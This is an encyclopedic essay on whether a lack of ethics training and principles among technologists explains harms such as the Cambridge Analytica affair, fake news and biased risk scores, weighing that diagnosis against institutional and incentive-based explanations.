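# Is a lack of ethics training and principles to blame for harmful digital technology?

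## The scandals of 2016 to 2018 and the claims in dispute

Tech ethics refers to the courses, codes, statements of principle, company teams and toolkits that spread through the technology industry and universities from about 2016. It grew out of a run of scandals over privacy, false news and biased software, and out of one explanation of them, the deficit diagnosis, which holds that digital technology does harm because the people who build it lack guiding principles and training in ethical reasoning. Critics raise the sociotechnical objection that harms arise from technology together with the institutions, incentives and power relations in which people make and use it, and that a course for engineers leaves these in place. Others think the harms should be remedied by law.

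Ethical reasoning is working out what one ought to do when other people's interests are at stake, and being able to give reasons for the answer. An incentive is anything that makes one choice more rewarding than another for the person choosing, such as a bonus for signing up more users. An institution is a set of rules and roles, like a company or a court, that lasts even as the people in it change. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, rules and organisations around it. If the technology is software that scores defendants, the system also includes the judge who reads the score and the county that bought the software.

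### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling firm in the British SCL group, worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. It became interested in Facebook after psychologists at the University of Cambridge found that the public pages a person "likes" on the site can predict their score on a standard personality test. The firm wanted these scores for American voters so that it could target advertisements by temperament. Early in 2014 it approached Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the university who already had a Facebook app.

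Facebook at that time let an app collect data about its users and also about their friends, who might never have heard of it. In April 2014 Facebook closed this route to new apps but gave existing ones another year. Kogan's app already existed, which made him an appealing partner, according to the *Complaint* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection regulator, filed against him and the firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix. In May 2014 Kogan asked Facebook for permission to go on collecting after the year was up. Facebook refused but left the app running, as Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO (2020), told Parliament in its final letter on the affair.

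Over the summer of 2014 a survey company recruited some 270,000 American Facebook users and paid them a few dollars each to answer questions and give the app access to their profiles. Half of the participants at first refused access. Kogan and the firm then added a notice promising not to download names or other identifying information. The FTC alleged that the promise was false because the app took each user's Facebook ID, which links to the user's profile. Kogan trained a model on the survey-takers' answers and likes, ran it on the likes of their friends, who had not taken the survey, and matched the resulting scores to voter records. By the end of May 2015 Cambridge Analytica held names, birthdays, locations, personality scores and a selection of likes for about 30 million Americans.

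Facebook reached the better-known figure, 87 million, by counting everyone who was a friend of the app's users when those users gave permission (Fortune, 2018), so it is best read as an upper limit on the number of people whose data the app collected. Cambridge Analytica's own figure, 30 million, refers to the data it licensed from Kogan.

The main source on what Facebook knew, and when, is the *Complaint* (2019) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies tell investors. In September 2015 employees in Facebook's political advertising group asked for an investigation into whether Cambridge Analytica, which they had described as "sketchy (to say the least)", was harvesting user data. On 11 December 2015 *The Guardian* reported the Kogan arrangement. A Facebook employee contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica the same day, and within days both confirmed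 that Kogan had passed on personality scores. The employee concluded that this broke Facebook's Platform Policy, which had forbidden developers to sell user data since at least 2012, and told them to delete the data. In June 2016 Kogan admitted that he had also handed over underlying profile data.

The SEC alleged that more than 30 Facebook employees, including senior managers, learned of the violation, but that the company kept telling investors that misuse of user data was a hypothetical risk. According to the SEC, Facebook's press office told reporters in March 2017 that the company's investigation had found nothing to suggest wrongdoing. The SEC also alleged that Facebook first acknowledged the matter publicly on 16 March 2018, when it knew that *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* were about to publish. Facebook paid $100 million to settle these allegations without admitting or denying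 them, as the law firm Hunton noted. It paid another $5 billion to the FTC over a separate charge that it had violated an earlier privacy order.

It is much less clear whether any of this moved votes, and no one has proven that it swung an election. The ICO reviewed 700 terabytes of seized material and found mostly well-known methods and freely available software. It judged that the models' predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not been used to train them, and it found scepticism about the predictions inside the firm. It could not determine whether any particular part of a campaign had used Kogan's data, but it concluded that the data, which covered American voters, could not have played a part in the Brexit referendum. The best-documented harm is therefore that tens of millions of people lost control of their data without knowing it.

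Litigation over the affair has continued since Cambridge Analytica collapsed in 2018. In August 2026 Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to pay 46 states and two territories $459 million over it, as part of a much larger settlement about harm to children, according to Kint (2026) in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*. New Mexico went to trial alone. In September a jury found that Facebook had deceived its users, according to CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case*, and in October a judge set the penalty at $25 billion. The judge counted 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years and found that Facebook kept making promises after its employees had warned that it could not keep them, according to Hendricks (2026) in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. Meta's lawyers argued that the state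 never showed that any New Mexican had seen, relied on or been harmed by the statements. Meta has said it will appeal, and experts expect it to have good grounds for a reduction, according to Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*.

### False news and biased risk scores

Facebook faced public criticism well before March 2018. Eleven days after the 2016 election, the editorial board of *The New York Times* attacked it for failing to stop the spread of falsehoods. *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* opens with this episode. BuzzFeed News had just reported that in the three months before the vote, false election stories drew more likes and shares on Facebook than mainstream news did. *Marginalizing the Mainstream* recounts that some of those stories came from sites in Macedonia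 whose owners preferred pro-Trump material because it earned them far more money.

Allcott and Gentzkow (2017), in *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, measured the reach of false news using browsing data, fact-checkers' archives and a survey. Facebook users shared the known false stories that favoured Trump 30 million times, and those that favoured Hillary Clinton 8 million times. But the average adult saw only one or perhaps several such stories, and just over half of those who remembered seeing them believed them. Only 14% of Americans called social media their most important source of election news. On Twitter, Bovet and Makse (2019), in *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, found that a quarter of the tweets linking to news outlets in the five months before the vote spread fake or extremely biased news. These counts of shares and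 tweets show that a great deal of false news circulated, but they don't measure how many votes it changed.

The dispute over risk scores was different because the parties disagreed about whether there was a fault at all. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a risk-scoring algorithm used in American criminal courts wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Other researchers disputed that this amounted to bias, and the argument helped to launch the research field of algorithmic fairness (Green, 2021, *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*).

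Much of the argument was about what "biased" means. In an invented example, a tool scores two groups of 100 defendants. In both groups, 60% of the people with a high score reoffend and 20% of those with a low score do, so a score means the same thing whoever receives it. In group A, 75 people score high and 25 score low, so 45 + 5 = 50 reoffend. Of the 50 who do not, 30 had a high score, an error rate of 60%. In group B, 50 score high and 50 score low, so 30 + 10 = 40 reoffend. Of the 60 who do not, 20 had a high score, an error rate of 33%. The tool is fair by one reasonable standard and unfair by another. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can in general satisfy both standards, so someone has to choose between them.

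### "Ethics" as the name for what was missing

By 2018 people in quite different positions were describing what had gone wrong as a problem of ethics. ABET, which accredits American engineering and computing degrees, discussed the Cambridge Analytica story that year alongside a fatal bridge collapse in Florida from the same week. It treated both as engineering disasters and called for degree programmes to turn out ethical graduates. Yonatan Zunger, a former Google privacy engineer quoted in Quartz, wrote that computer science "hasn't yet encountered consequences". Meanwhile, engineers at Google were protesting against a military contract to analyse drone footage. According to Green, himself a critic of tech ethics, many in industry and universities concluded that engineers had produced unethical technologies because they had no training in ethical reasoning and engineering practice had few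 ethical principles.

The response was fast. In November 2017 Casey Fiesler, a professor of information science, shared an open spreadsheet of tech ethics courses, which soon listed more than 200. Also in 2017, New York University's AI Now Institute, a Princeton programme on AI and ethics, and a joint initiative of MIT and Harvard started work. Two annual research conferences on fairness and ethics in computing first met in February 2018. Four philanthropies put up $3.5 million to build ethics into undergraduate computer science. Most of these figures come from Green.

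Companies and governments wrote AI principles, short public statements of the values, such as fairness or transparency, that are supposed to guide their AI work. In one sample of 36 prominent documents, the number rose from two in 2014 to sixteen in 2018. A wider search in 2019 found 84, more than a third of them from the United States and Britain and none from Africa or South America. Some people also discussed a Hippocratic oath for data scientists, and one group drafted a code of 20 principles that included "I will respect human dignity".

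Engineering had been through something similar a century earlier. American engineering societies adopted their first codes of ethics in the 1910s. In *Must computer science students learn about ethics?*, Baecker connects the profession's concern with ethics to bridge failures and other disasters of the period, and describes how licensing and accreditation eventually brought the subject into engineering degrees. In computing, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional society, issued a code in 1972, replaced it in 1992 and revised it in 2018. ABET requires some ethics teaching in the computing degrees it accredits.

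Computing had written principles in 2016, so anyone who blames harmful technology on a lack of ethics training and principles must mean that few practitioners knew or followed those principles. Baecker offers some support for this. He writes that most large computer science departments, including those that supply the big technology companies, do not seek accreditation or require an ethics course, and that many of those that do require one make it very short. He gives no figures and relies on his own research and a conversation with an ABET executive.

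### Three claims

People usually put forward the deficit diagnosis, and the programme of courses and codes that came with it, as a single position. It contains three claims:

- (a) Technologists lack ethical training, concern or principles.
- (b) That lack caused the harms.
- (c) Supplying what is missing would reduce the harms.

It is easy to argue from (a) to (c) without noticing that the argument relies on (b). Claim (c) can be true even when (b) is false, so refuting (b) does not refute (c), though it is easy to think it does. Suppose diners fall ill because a restaurant's refrigerator failed overnight and the chicken spoiled. The cooks had all the usual hygiene training, so no gap in it caused the illness. A course that taught them to check the temperature of every tray each morning would still prevent the next outbreak.

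Suppose instead that the cook who set up the kitchen years ago did not know how long chicken has to roast and wrote down too short a time, which made diners ill. Since then the owner has built the menu, staffing and prices around that time, and fires anyone who slows the line. Teaching today's cooks the right time would not change how long they roast the chicken. Ignorance did cause the harm, so (b) is true, but (c) is false.

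Claim (b) is worth arguing about only if it means that technologists fell short of what one could ordinarily expect of them, and that this explains why things went wrong. In a weaker sense, the missing temperature check in the first case was also a cause, since with it nobody would have fallen ill. But in that sense the lack of anything that would have helped is a cause, including the lack of a second refrigerator, and (b) becomes little more than a restatement of (c).

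Claim (a) is also imprecise, because training, concern and principles are different things. A programmer may care a great deal about users without having taken an ethics course, or may know the ACM code by heart and ignore it.

Facebook's conduct in December 2015 can be used to argue for or against (b). A person who doubts (b) can point out that the employee who looked into Kogan's transfer had a written rule and applied it within days. A defender can answer that the rule covered only what developers did with data, not whether Facebook owed its users a warning, and that ethics courses are meant to teach people to ask that kind of question. Even someone who asked it would have needed the standing to get a warning sent.

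Surveys and interviews with developers bear on claim (a), and histories of particular cases bear on claim (b). The most direct evidence on claim (c) comes from comparing the behavior of people who have taken an ethics course or been shown a code of ethics with that of similar people who have not.

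## The case that technologists lack ethics training and principles

The best-known argument that technologists lack ethics training and principles came from Yonatan Zunger, a former Google engineer, within a week of the Cambridge Analytica story breaking. He made it first in tweets, which appear in order in Memex's *Will computer science have an ethical reckoning?*, and then at greater length in The Boston Globe's *Computer science faces an ethics crisis. The Cambridge Analytica scandal proves it* (2018). Zunger, who started out as a physicist, thought computing lacked something that physicists take for granted.

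He argued that other sciences have each had disasters that changed how they train newcomers. Chemistry had dynamite and poison gas, physics had Hiroshima, and medicine had thalidomide and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. People in each field had mostly seen the good it could do, but these events showed them that others could use their work to cause harm. Computing has had disasters too, such as the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software killed three people. Zunger thinks people in computing never learned this lesson and still treat safety and ethics "as specialities, rather than the foundations of all design".

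He faults the culture more than the coursework. He noted that physics departments rarely run ethics courses, and that he learned ethics as a graduate student from two professors, one who told stories about the anti-war movement and another who talked obliquely about his classified work on nuclear weapons. In software, reliability specialists already ask what will happen if a server fails. He proposed that they ask in the same way what will happen if a malicious customer gets hold of the product.

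Zunger thought that engineers who put safety first would probably never have released the Graph API, the Facebook interface that Cambridge Analytica used. But he also wrote that it had alarmed many engineers since its launch in 2010. If so, many people had noticed the danger, and either the people in charge had not, or those who had could not stop them. To address the second possibility, Zunger, the most quoted advocate of the view that technologists lack ethics training, wanted enforcement as well as courses. If breaking the profession's rules ended an engineer's career, an employer could not easily replace someone who refused to break them. He also blamed business leaders who rush products out, confident that no one will hold them to account.

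### Ethics as someone else's job

Later in 2018, Casey Fiesler, who compiled the spreadsheet of tech ethics courses, took up Zunger's point about specialities in *What Our Tech Ethics Crisis Says About the State of Computer Science*, published by How We Get to Next. She disagreed with a claim she kept hearing, that developers are simply unethical people. She described a computer scientist who presented an algorithm to identify gang crimes and, when asked about unintended side effects, replied, "I'm just an engineer." In another case, a researcher who had helped to make a realistic fake video of Barack Obama told a reporter that considering the implications was other people's job.

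Fiesler does not expect engineers to foresee every consequence, but she faults those who believe that foreseeing consequences is not part of their job. An electrician who leaves live wires lying about on a building site cannot excuse this by saying that the site's safety engineer should have spotted them. When Fiesler showed the Obama video to her own students and asked how people might use it, their resounding answer was fake news. They were taking an ethics class at a time when fake news was constantly in the headlines, so this was an easy test. Still, their answer suggests that people can see some harms without special expertise once somebody asks.

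She puts much of the blame on how universities teach ethics. They usually teach it in a separate class near the end of the degree, after students have spent years forming an idea of computer science that excludes it. In the early 1990s, a government-funded expert group recommended teaching ethics within the core technical courses. A department chair objected in a letter to the profession's main magazine that discussing the social impact of computing "is not doing computer science".

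Harvard began trying the integrated approach in 2017. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2019) traces it to two popular elective courses, where even students earnestly committed to ethical reasoning lost sight of it once they became absorbed in a technical design task. If the problem is forgetting, a stand-alone course is a poor remedy, because students practise ethics there without technical work to distract them. At Harvard, therefore, a philosopher teaches one or two meetings of an ordinary computing course and sets an assignment on that course's material. In the machine learning course, students discuss what makes discrimination wrong and study the conflict between fairness standards that the courtroom risk scores exposed. Then they design a hiring algorithm and defend their choices.

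These modules are supposed to teach students to spot ethical problems, reason about them and explain their conclusions to others. Grosz and colleagues expected the effect to compound as students met such problems in course after course, until thinking about them became a habit. They did not think one module would produce an ethical designer.

### The optimisation mindset

Another charge is that computing students absorb the wrong values, rather than none. In *System Error* (2021), Reich, Sahami and Weinstein, a philosopher, a computer scientist and a political scientist who taught an ethics and policy course together at Stanford, describe an "optimisation mindset". Optimising means expressing a goal as a quantity and looking for the best way to raise or lower it. Computer science courses train students to do this well, but seldom to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing or whether the quantity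 captures it. Reich said in Stanford HAI's *Rebooting the System* (2021) that Facebook wanted to connect people, but its main measure of success was how many people were on the platform, which is a poor measure of human connection.

The book's clearest case is a tool that Amazon began building in 2014 to screen résumés. Such a system learns from past applicants' résumés and the record of who got the job, and predicts which new applicants the company would hire. Amazon's version marked down résumés that included the term "women", though nobody had set out to build a sexist tool. The company tried to remove the bias but could not be sure it had removed all of it, and scrapped the project.

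Reich and colleagues do not think better-educated engineers would be enough. They also want regulation, and in the Stanford HAI interview Reich listed antitrust action, independent audits of algorithms and a comprehensive American privacy law. Their reason is that designers make choices for millions of people who have no say, however carefully the designers think about them. For example, the designers of an encrypted messaging service choose privacy over the ability of the police to catch criminals on behalf of everyone who uses it.

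### From noticing to acting

None of these writers explains in detail how a lack of training leads to a harmful product. In 1983, the psychologist James Rest offered a general account of moral action that can supply that explanation. Narvaez (2009) reports in *Assessing Ethical Skills* that educators have used it for decades to design teaching. In Rest's model, to do the right thing a person has to notice a moral issue, judge what ought to be done, want to do it more than the alternatives, and carry it out.

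An engineer might work on a team that is building a résumé screener like Amazon's and has to decide whether to train it on the company's past hiring decisions.

1. Noticing. The engineer has to realise that the company has mostly hired men, that the model will treat whatever those men had in common as merit, and that women will lose interviews without knowing why. Nothing on the screen gives this away. The more faithfully the model copies past decisions, the better it scores in testing.
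2. Judging. Is it enough to make the model ignore the word "women", when the names of colleges and sports teams carry some of the same information? Should men and women get interviews at equal rates? Is the problem bad enough to delay the launch?
3. Motivation. The engineer has to care about the answer more than about the deadline, a bonus or a reputation for being easy to work with.
4. Acting. Someone has to run the test, explain the result to a manager who wants to ship, and keep going after hearing that it can wait until the next version.

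If any step fails, the biased screener goes out. The steps also draw on different abilities. In *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development* (2026), Pappas and Berne stress Rest's point that competence at one does not guarantee competence at another. They report that across reviews of the research, measures of moral judgment explain roughly 10 to 15% of the variation in moral behaviour. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4, so people who reason better about moral problems tend to behave better, but most of the differences between people remain unexplained.

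Courses, codes and oaths help with different steps. A course like Harvard's mainly helps with noticing and judging, although practice in explaining one's conclusions should also help with acting. A code of ethics helps with judging, since the engineer can see from it that the profession has already ruled out discrimination. If the profession enforces the code, it also helps with acting, because the engineer can tell the manager that shipping the screener would break the rules. An oath mainly helps with motivation, since someone who has publicly promised to put people's welfare first may find it harder to let a deadline override it.

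How much an ethics course can achieve depends on where engineers fall short in the steps from noticing a problem to fixing it. Suppose 1,000 engineers face the screener decision. 400 notice the problem, 200 judge that the launch should wait, 100 care enough to risk annoying their manager, and 25 do something that works. If the later proportions stayed the same, a course that doubled the number who notice would double the number who succeed to 50. Now suppose that 900 notice, half of those judge that the launch should wait, and half of those care enough to act, but only one in a hundred of that last group succeeds, or about two people. Teaching the other 100 engineers to notice would add practically no successes. The deficit diagnosis holds only if the real world is more like the first case.

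### Oaths and licences

Many people who blame a lack of ethics training and principles look to medicine for a model. Doctors know far more than their patients, can do them serious harm and work under financial pressure. So they train for years, take an oath, need a licence and can be sued for malpractice. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quoted Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist and visiting researcher at Google, as saying that people who work on AI, unlike doctors, need no licence and may never meet the people their work affects most. She nevertheless called digital Hippocratic oaths a step in the right direction.

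People continue to propose such oaths. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, Suskind (2025), a surgeon, proposed a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Suskind had the idea after watching a son recite the medical oath. Engineers would promise not to make tools that people cannot oversee, control or reverse, and to ask before each release who benefits and who bears the risks. Asking this would prompt them to notice how a tool affects people. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* asks people who work on AI to speak up when their conscience conflicts with the demands of their profession. It also acknowledges that individuals vary widely in their power to speak out or change anything, which an oath cannot give them.

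In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) traces harmful AI mainly to its engineers, who either lack the skill to build better systems or have orders not to. The article opens with the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out in 2020 to diagnose Covid-19 or predict its course. One review examined 62 such models and found none fit for clinical use, partly because of basic errors in training and testing. Some hospitals were already using such tools. Sharma, a law professor, sees incompetence in this episode, and also an ethical failure in selling half-finished products to desperate hospitals.

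Under this proposal, anyone building commercial AI products in the United States would need a licence, while pure research would be exempt. A federal board of engineers and members of the public would decide what counts as AI engineering, set technical and ethical standards, and discipline people who fell short of them. Degree programmes would have to teach ethics. American courts have generally refused to treat bad programming as malpractice, reasoning that programmers have no licensing system or enforceable professional code. A licence would therefore expose engineers to malpractice claims, but it would protect those who could show they had followed accepted practice.

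The engineer with the résumé screener could now tell the manager that shipping without a test for bias could end the engineer's career, and that a replacement would run the same risk. This adds specific institutions to Zunger's argument about enforcement. No course can help engineers whose employers stop them from building better systems. The argument addresses their situation by changing incentives, and so it concedes part of the sociotechnical objection.

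Schneier on Security's *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) observes that people have argued about licensing software engineers for decades. Sharma's licensing proposal has come up at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham professor Chinmayi Sharma imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. One obstacle is deciding whom to license. Fiesler pointed out that Kogan was a psychology researcher, that the Cambridge Analytica whistleblower Christopher Wylie was a self-taught data scientist, and that Mark Zuckerberg left Harvard without a degree. A licensing requirement might not have covered any of them, and neither might a required ethics course for computer science majors. Sharma also takes seriously the worry that licensed professions tend to protect their members from competition. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt has objected to the medical analogy itself,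 arguing that AI developers lack medicine's common aims and legal accountability.

### The courses in 2025 and 2026

Many computing degrees still don't require ethics teaching, which gives some support to the claim that technologists lack training. In *Do I Have to Take This Class?*, Weichert, Kim and colleagues (2025) checked the degree requirements of 250 universities in 33 countries, most of them highly ranked or research-intensive. A third required a separate computing ethics course and 46% offered none. In *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, Barkhuff and Zegura (2026) also counted ethics taught inside technical courses, and found that 55% of a random sample of American programmes required ethics in some form. Accreditation was a major reason programmes required it.

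Some evidence also supports Baecker's impression that the departments supplying the big technology companies are among the least likely to require ethics. Weichert and colleagues found that, among American universities in a world top 200 for computer science, those that required a separate ethics course had an average rank of 120, while those that offered none averaged 65. However, they did not count ethics teaching embedded in other courses, so a university that taught ethics only in Harvard-style modules would appear to offer nothing.

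The current international computer science curriculum guidelines treat society, ethics and the profession as a separate subject area. Some universities, including Stanford and Toronto, also embed ethics in their computer science courses, but the success of this approach depends heavily on how much the instructors know about ethics, according to *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025). In *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, Dougherty (2026) found that Harvard's ethics modules now reach every major branch of undergraduate computer science except the theory of computation, which Dougherty would include too. For example, after proving that no program can reliably check every other program for a given kind of behaviour, a lecturer could spend ten minutes asking students which products are advertised as doing so.

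Other teachers are using AI to make up for the shortage of instructors. Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, had 45 science and engineering undergraduates discuss a technology in groups that included several chatbots, each with its own ethical outlook, and another chatbot as moderator. The students listed the people the technology might affect, wrote reviews of it in those people's voices, picked out the worst problems and proposed solutions, within about 75 minutes. The researchers measured success by ethical sensitivity, which is Rest's first step.

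Pappas and Berne think engineering ethics has gone wrong here. Since about 2000, they argue, teachers have treated misconduct as a lack of knowledge and have done much more to help students notice and judge ethical problems than to motivate them and help them act. In their own course at the University of Virginia, students rehearse what they would say to a boss, on the assumption that they already know what is right. Pappas and Berne also consider it rational for a junior engineer to stay silent in a workplace that punishes speaking up, and they hold employers responsible for changing such workplaces. As ethics teachers, they thus accept much of what critics say about institutions.

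Whether ethics teaching changes conduct is a separate question. Most courses have measured their effects by asking students about their satisfaction and awareness, according to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026). The teaching is not new, either. Brown, Xie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on teaching ethics in computing and count at least 40 years of published research on the subject.

### Where the diagnosis fits best

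A lack of ethics training is most convincing as an explanation for harms that nobody intended or foresaw. Amazon gained nothing from a hiring screener that marked women down, and it lost the work it had put in. The profit motive may explain why a team hurried, but not why anyone would want that result. Grosz and colleagues give the similar example of self-driving cars that could not cope with jaywalkers. In such cases, a well-timed question might have been enough to prevent the harm, because people had good reason to fix the problem once they saw it.

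Ethics training would not have prevented a harm that nobody could have foreseen, so a lack of training can be blamed only for harms that a reasonably trained person would have caught. Those harms are hard to identify fairly in hindsight, when the danger looks obvious.

A lack of ethics training explains deliberate conduct much less well. Fiesler herself set Cambridge Analytica apart from her other examples because it involved people who meant to do wrong. Facebook's own employees had warned it about the promises at issue in the New Mexico case, so a lack of awareness was evidently not the problem there.

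It would count against the diagnosis as a general explanation if most developers already recognised ethical problems in their work and failed only at the later steps. So would many case histories in which someone raised the problem in time and lost the argument, or evidence that trained and untrained developers made the same choices when they were free to choose. A single failed course would prove little, since defenders of the diagnosis could reply that it was the wrong kind of course. Fiesler would expect little from a stand-alone class at the end of a degree. Repeated teaching inside technical courses is a fairer test, because its designers said in advance that the effect should grow.

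## The case that institutions, incentives and design choices cause the harm

Ben Green, who studies the social effects of technology, makes the sociotechnical objection most directly in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*. He says little about claim (a), that engineers lack ethics training and principles. He denies (b), arguing that the harms have other sources, and doubts (c) because courses and principles leave those sources in place.

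### Green's charges against tech ethics

Green argues that the principles are too vague to settle disputes and that nobody can enforce them. The ACM code, for example, asks computing professionals to contribute to society and human well-being. People on both sides of the argument over courtroom risk scores could endorse a principle of fairness and still disagree about which error rates to equalise. Even when a principle clearly forbids something, company ethics boards cannot veto projects, and the ACM has little power to punish members who break its code. A company could fix the vagueness by specifying a test that a product must pass, but this would not help if the product's manager could ignore a failed test.

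Green also thinks tech ethics concentrates too much on individual engineers and their design decisions, on the assumption that well-meaning people with better methods would build better products. Engineers seldom decide corporate strategy. Executives can hide a project's purpose from the people working on it, and those who find out and protest often resign or lose their jobs while the project continues. He traces the harms to business models that depend on collecting data about everyone, to monopoly power, to exploited workers and natural resources, and to the exclusion of women, minorities and non-experts from decisions about technology.

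Once a company adopts ethics, staff have to present it as good for business. A LinkedIn engineer defended algorithmic fairness by arguing that a very biased product eventually limits the growth of its user base. This is a good reason to fix a biased product, but it doesn't apply when the fix would lose money. Microsoft published AI principles and promised not to deploy facial recognition where it would endanger democratic freedoms, then invested in a company whose facial recognition supported military surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. Green also cites Google's firing of Timnit Gebru, a leader of its ethics team. He concludes that companies can use ethics to protect their reputations and hold off regulation without changing much, which critics call ethics washing.

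He proposes studying who decides what counts as ethical, and what happens as a result. In practice, he notes, "ethics" can mean moral justice, corporate values, legal risk or compliance. If a company's legal department has the final say, "ethics" there will mean legal risk. Someone concerned with justice would ask whether the résumé screener that marks women down wrongs them. The communications department would ask whether it contradicts the company's published values, a lawyer whether rejected applicants could sue, and a compliance officer whether the team had filled in its bias assessment. The team could satisfy the lawyer and the compliance officer and still ship a screener that wrongs women.

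Much of Green's evidence consists of cases that went badly, which show that a company can publish principles and carry on as before, but not how often this happens. His definition of "tech ethics" also favours his conclusion. He mainly means the work of people and organisations that embrace the label, and he reports that many of the scholars and activists who resist harmful technology reject it. If the efforts that succeed go by another name, failures under the label are weaker evidence about whether ethical reasoning helps. Green considers moral philosophy essential to improving technology, but objects to what companies have made of it.

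### Bridges, tomatoes and bad apples

The idea that a machine can favour some people over others, whatever its users intend, owes much to the political theorist Langdon Winner. The best-known example in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Drawing on a biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner wrote that Moses made them too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from Jones Beach park. Joerges argued in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* that the story is false. New York already banned buses from its parkways, so buses could not have used them even if the bridges had been higher.

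Winner's tomato harvester is a better example, because the harm didn't require bad intent. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picks a row of tomatoes in one pass, and bred harder, less tasty tomatoes that could withstand it. The machine cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but at more than $50,000 it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. As far as Winner knew, nobody had accused the inventors of intending this. His explanation was that public agricultural research had long favoured big agricultural businesses. An ethics course might have led an engineer to ask about the farmworkers, but it would not have changed who set the research agenda or who could afford the machine.

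Winner also argued against the view that only the surrounding economic system matters. Adding electronic sorters to the harvester, for example, changed its effect on wealth and power in California farming. His work therefore supports close attention to design, which ethics teachers also want. He welcomed ethics courses for engineers when they began to spread, but thought engineers also had a duty to work out with others which choices about technology matter most. In *Design as an Arena of Choice* (Winner, 2002), he complained that engineers and social scientists seldom find ways to share what they know about such choices.

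*Microethics, Macroethics, and Professional Engineering Societies* (Herkert, 2004) distinguishes microethics, which concerns individuals and relations within the profession, from macroethics, which concerns the profession's collective responsibility and society's decisions about technology. Microethics covers whether to tell a manager that a résumé screener is biased, while macroethics covers whether employers should let software reject applicants at all. According to *Ways of thinking about and teaching ethical problem solving* (2005), most teaching and research in engineering ethics dealt with microethics.

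In *How Not to Teach Ethics* (MIT Faculty Newsletter, 2018), the sociologist Susan Silbey, then chair of the MIT faculty, favours the criminologist Edwin Sutherland's account from the 1940s, in which people learn to break rules much as they learn the rest of their job. Colleagues show them how to do it and how to justify it, and newcomers copy whatever gets rewarded. People still choose, but their organisation determines the consequences they face. Silbey argues that people call for ethics training after every scandal, from the robber barons to the financial crisis of 2008, because they see misconduct as the work of a few bad apples.

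Silbey takes the repeated scandals as a sign that the usual training has failed, but they don't establish that, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it. Her remedy is also a kind of teaching. Computer science students would study past technological catastrophes and how technologies turn into systems of social control, and future scientists would learn how different forms of funding affect a laboratory. She writes that ignorance of social structures is one source of unethical behaviour, so she too partly blames a lack of knowledge, though of sociology rather than ethics.

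### Incentives decide which features survive

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people who worked on ethics at large technology companies with headquarters or sizeable offices in California. One said that companies reward employees for revenue, product launches and clicks. At meetings, ethics staff nearly always discussed how hard it was to get any measure of ethics into annual performance reviews. Another interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot.

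Metcalf and colleagues found that three common beliefs in the industry limited what ethics staff could do: that talented engineers were the right people to judge the ethics of their own products, that technology could solve social problems, and that the market would reward the best solutions. Ethics staff therefore favoured checklists and software for measuring bias, which engineers would accept. But these tools could give the impression that the ethical work was finished once somebody had used them.

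Rewards like these can shape a product even if nobody intends harm. Suppose engineers at a social media company test 100 changes to its app. The company keeps the fifty that make people stay longer and drops the fifty that make them leave sooner. Ten of the changes it keeps work by making it hard to stop using the app, which the company does not measure. An ethics course then persuades the engineers behind five of these ten to withdraw them, but the other five ship. The next year, colleagues who never took the course propose the withdrawn five again, and these pass the same test. If the company instead dropped every change that users later said they regretted, it would probably drop all ten, even if none of its engineers had taken an ethics course.

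The example shows that training the people who propose features may achieve little while the test stays the same. But an ethics course might prompt the people who set the test to choose the new one.

Managers can also have financial reasons not to clean up their platforms. In July 2018 Twitter reported that it had lost a million monthly users in three months, partly because it had put cleaning up the platform ahead of growth. Its shares fell by about a fifth in a day. New European privacy rules were among the other causes of the lost users, but a manager at another company could easily conclude that investors punish this sort of clean-up. An executive told Metcalf and colleagues that a company that follows rules nobody has imposed puts itself at a disadvantage to its competitors.

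Seventeen interviews can show what obstacles ethics staff perceive, but not how much their work changes products. Metcalf and colleagues also note that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, so the successes of ethics staff are harder to see than their failures. One engineer they interviewed thought the vast majority of people in technology were not yet moved by ethics, as we would expect if the deficit diagnosis were right.

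### Division of labour hides the consequences

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem of many hands into the ethics of computing in the 1990s. The problem is that when many people each contribute a small part to a result, it is hard to hold anyone responsible for it. One of her main examples was the Therac-25 radiation machine.

An earlier model had hardware that cut off the beam if the settings were dangerous. The manufacturer left this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of which it reused from older machines. The old software had faults that nobody had noticed because the hardware had stopped them from hurting anyone. Operators saw so many cryptic error messages that they got used to pressing a key and carrying on. The old code's programmers could assume that the hardware would catch mistakes, the Therac-25's designers could assume that the code had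 proved reliable in use, and operators could assume that the machine would not let them continue if it was about to burn a patient.

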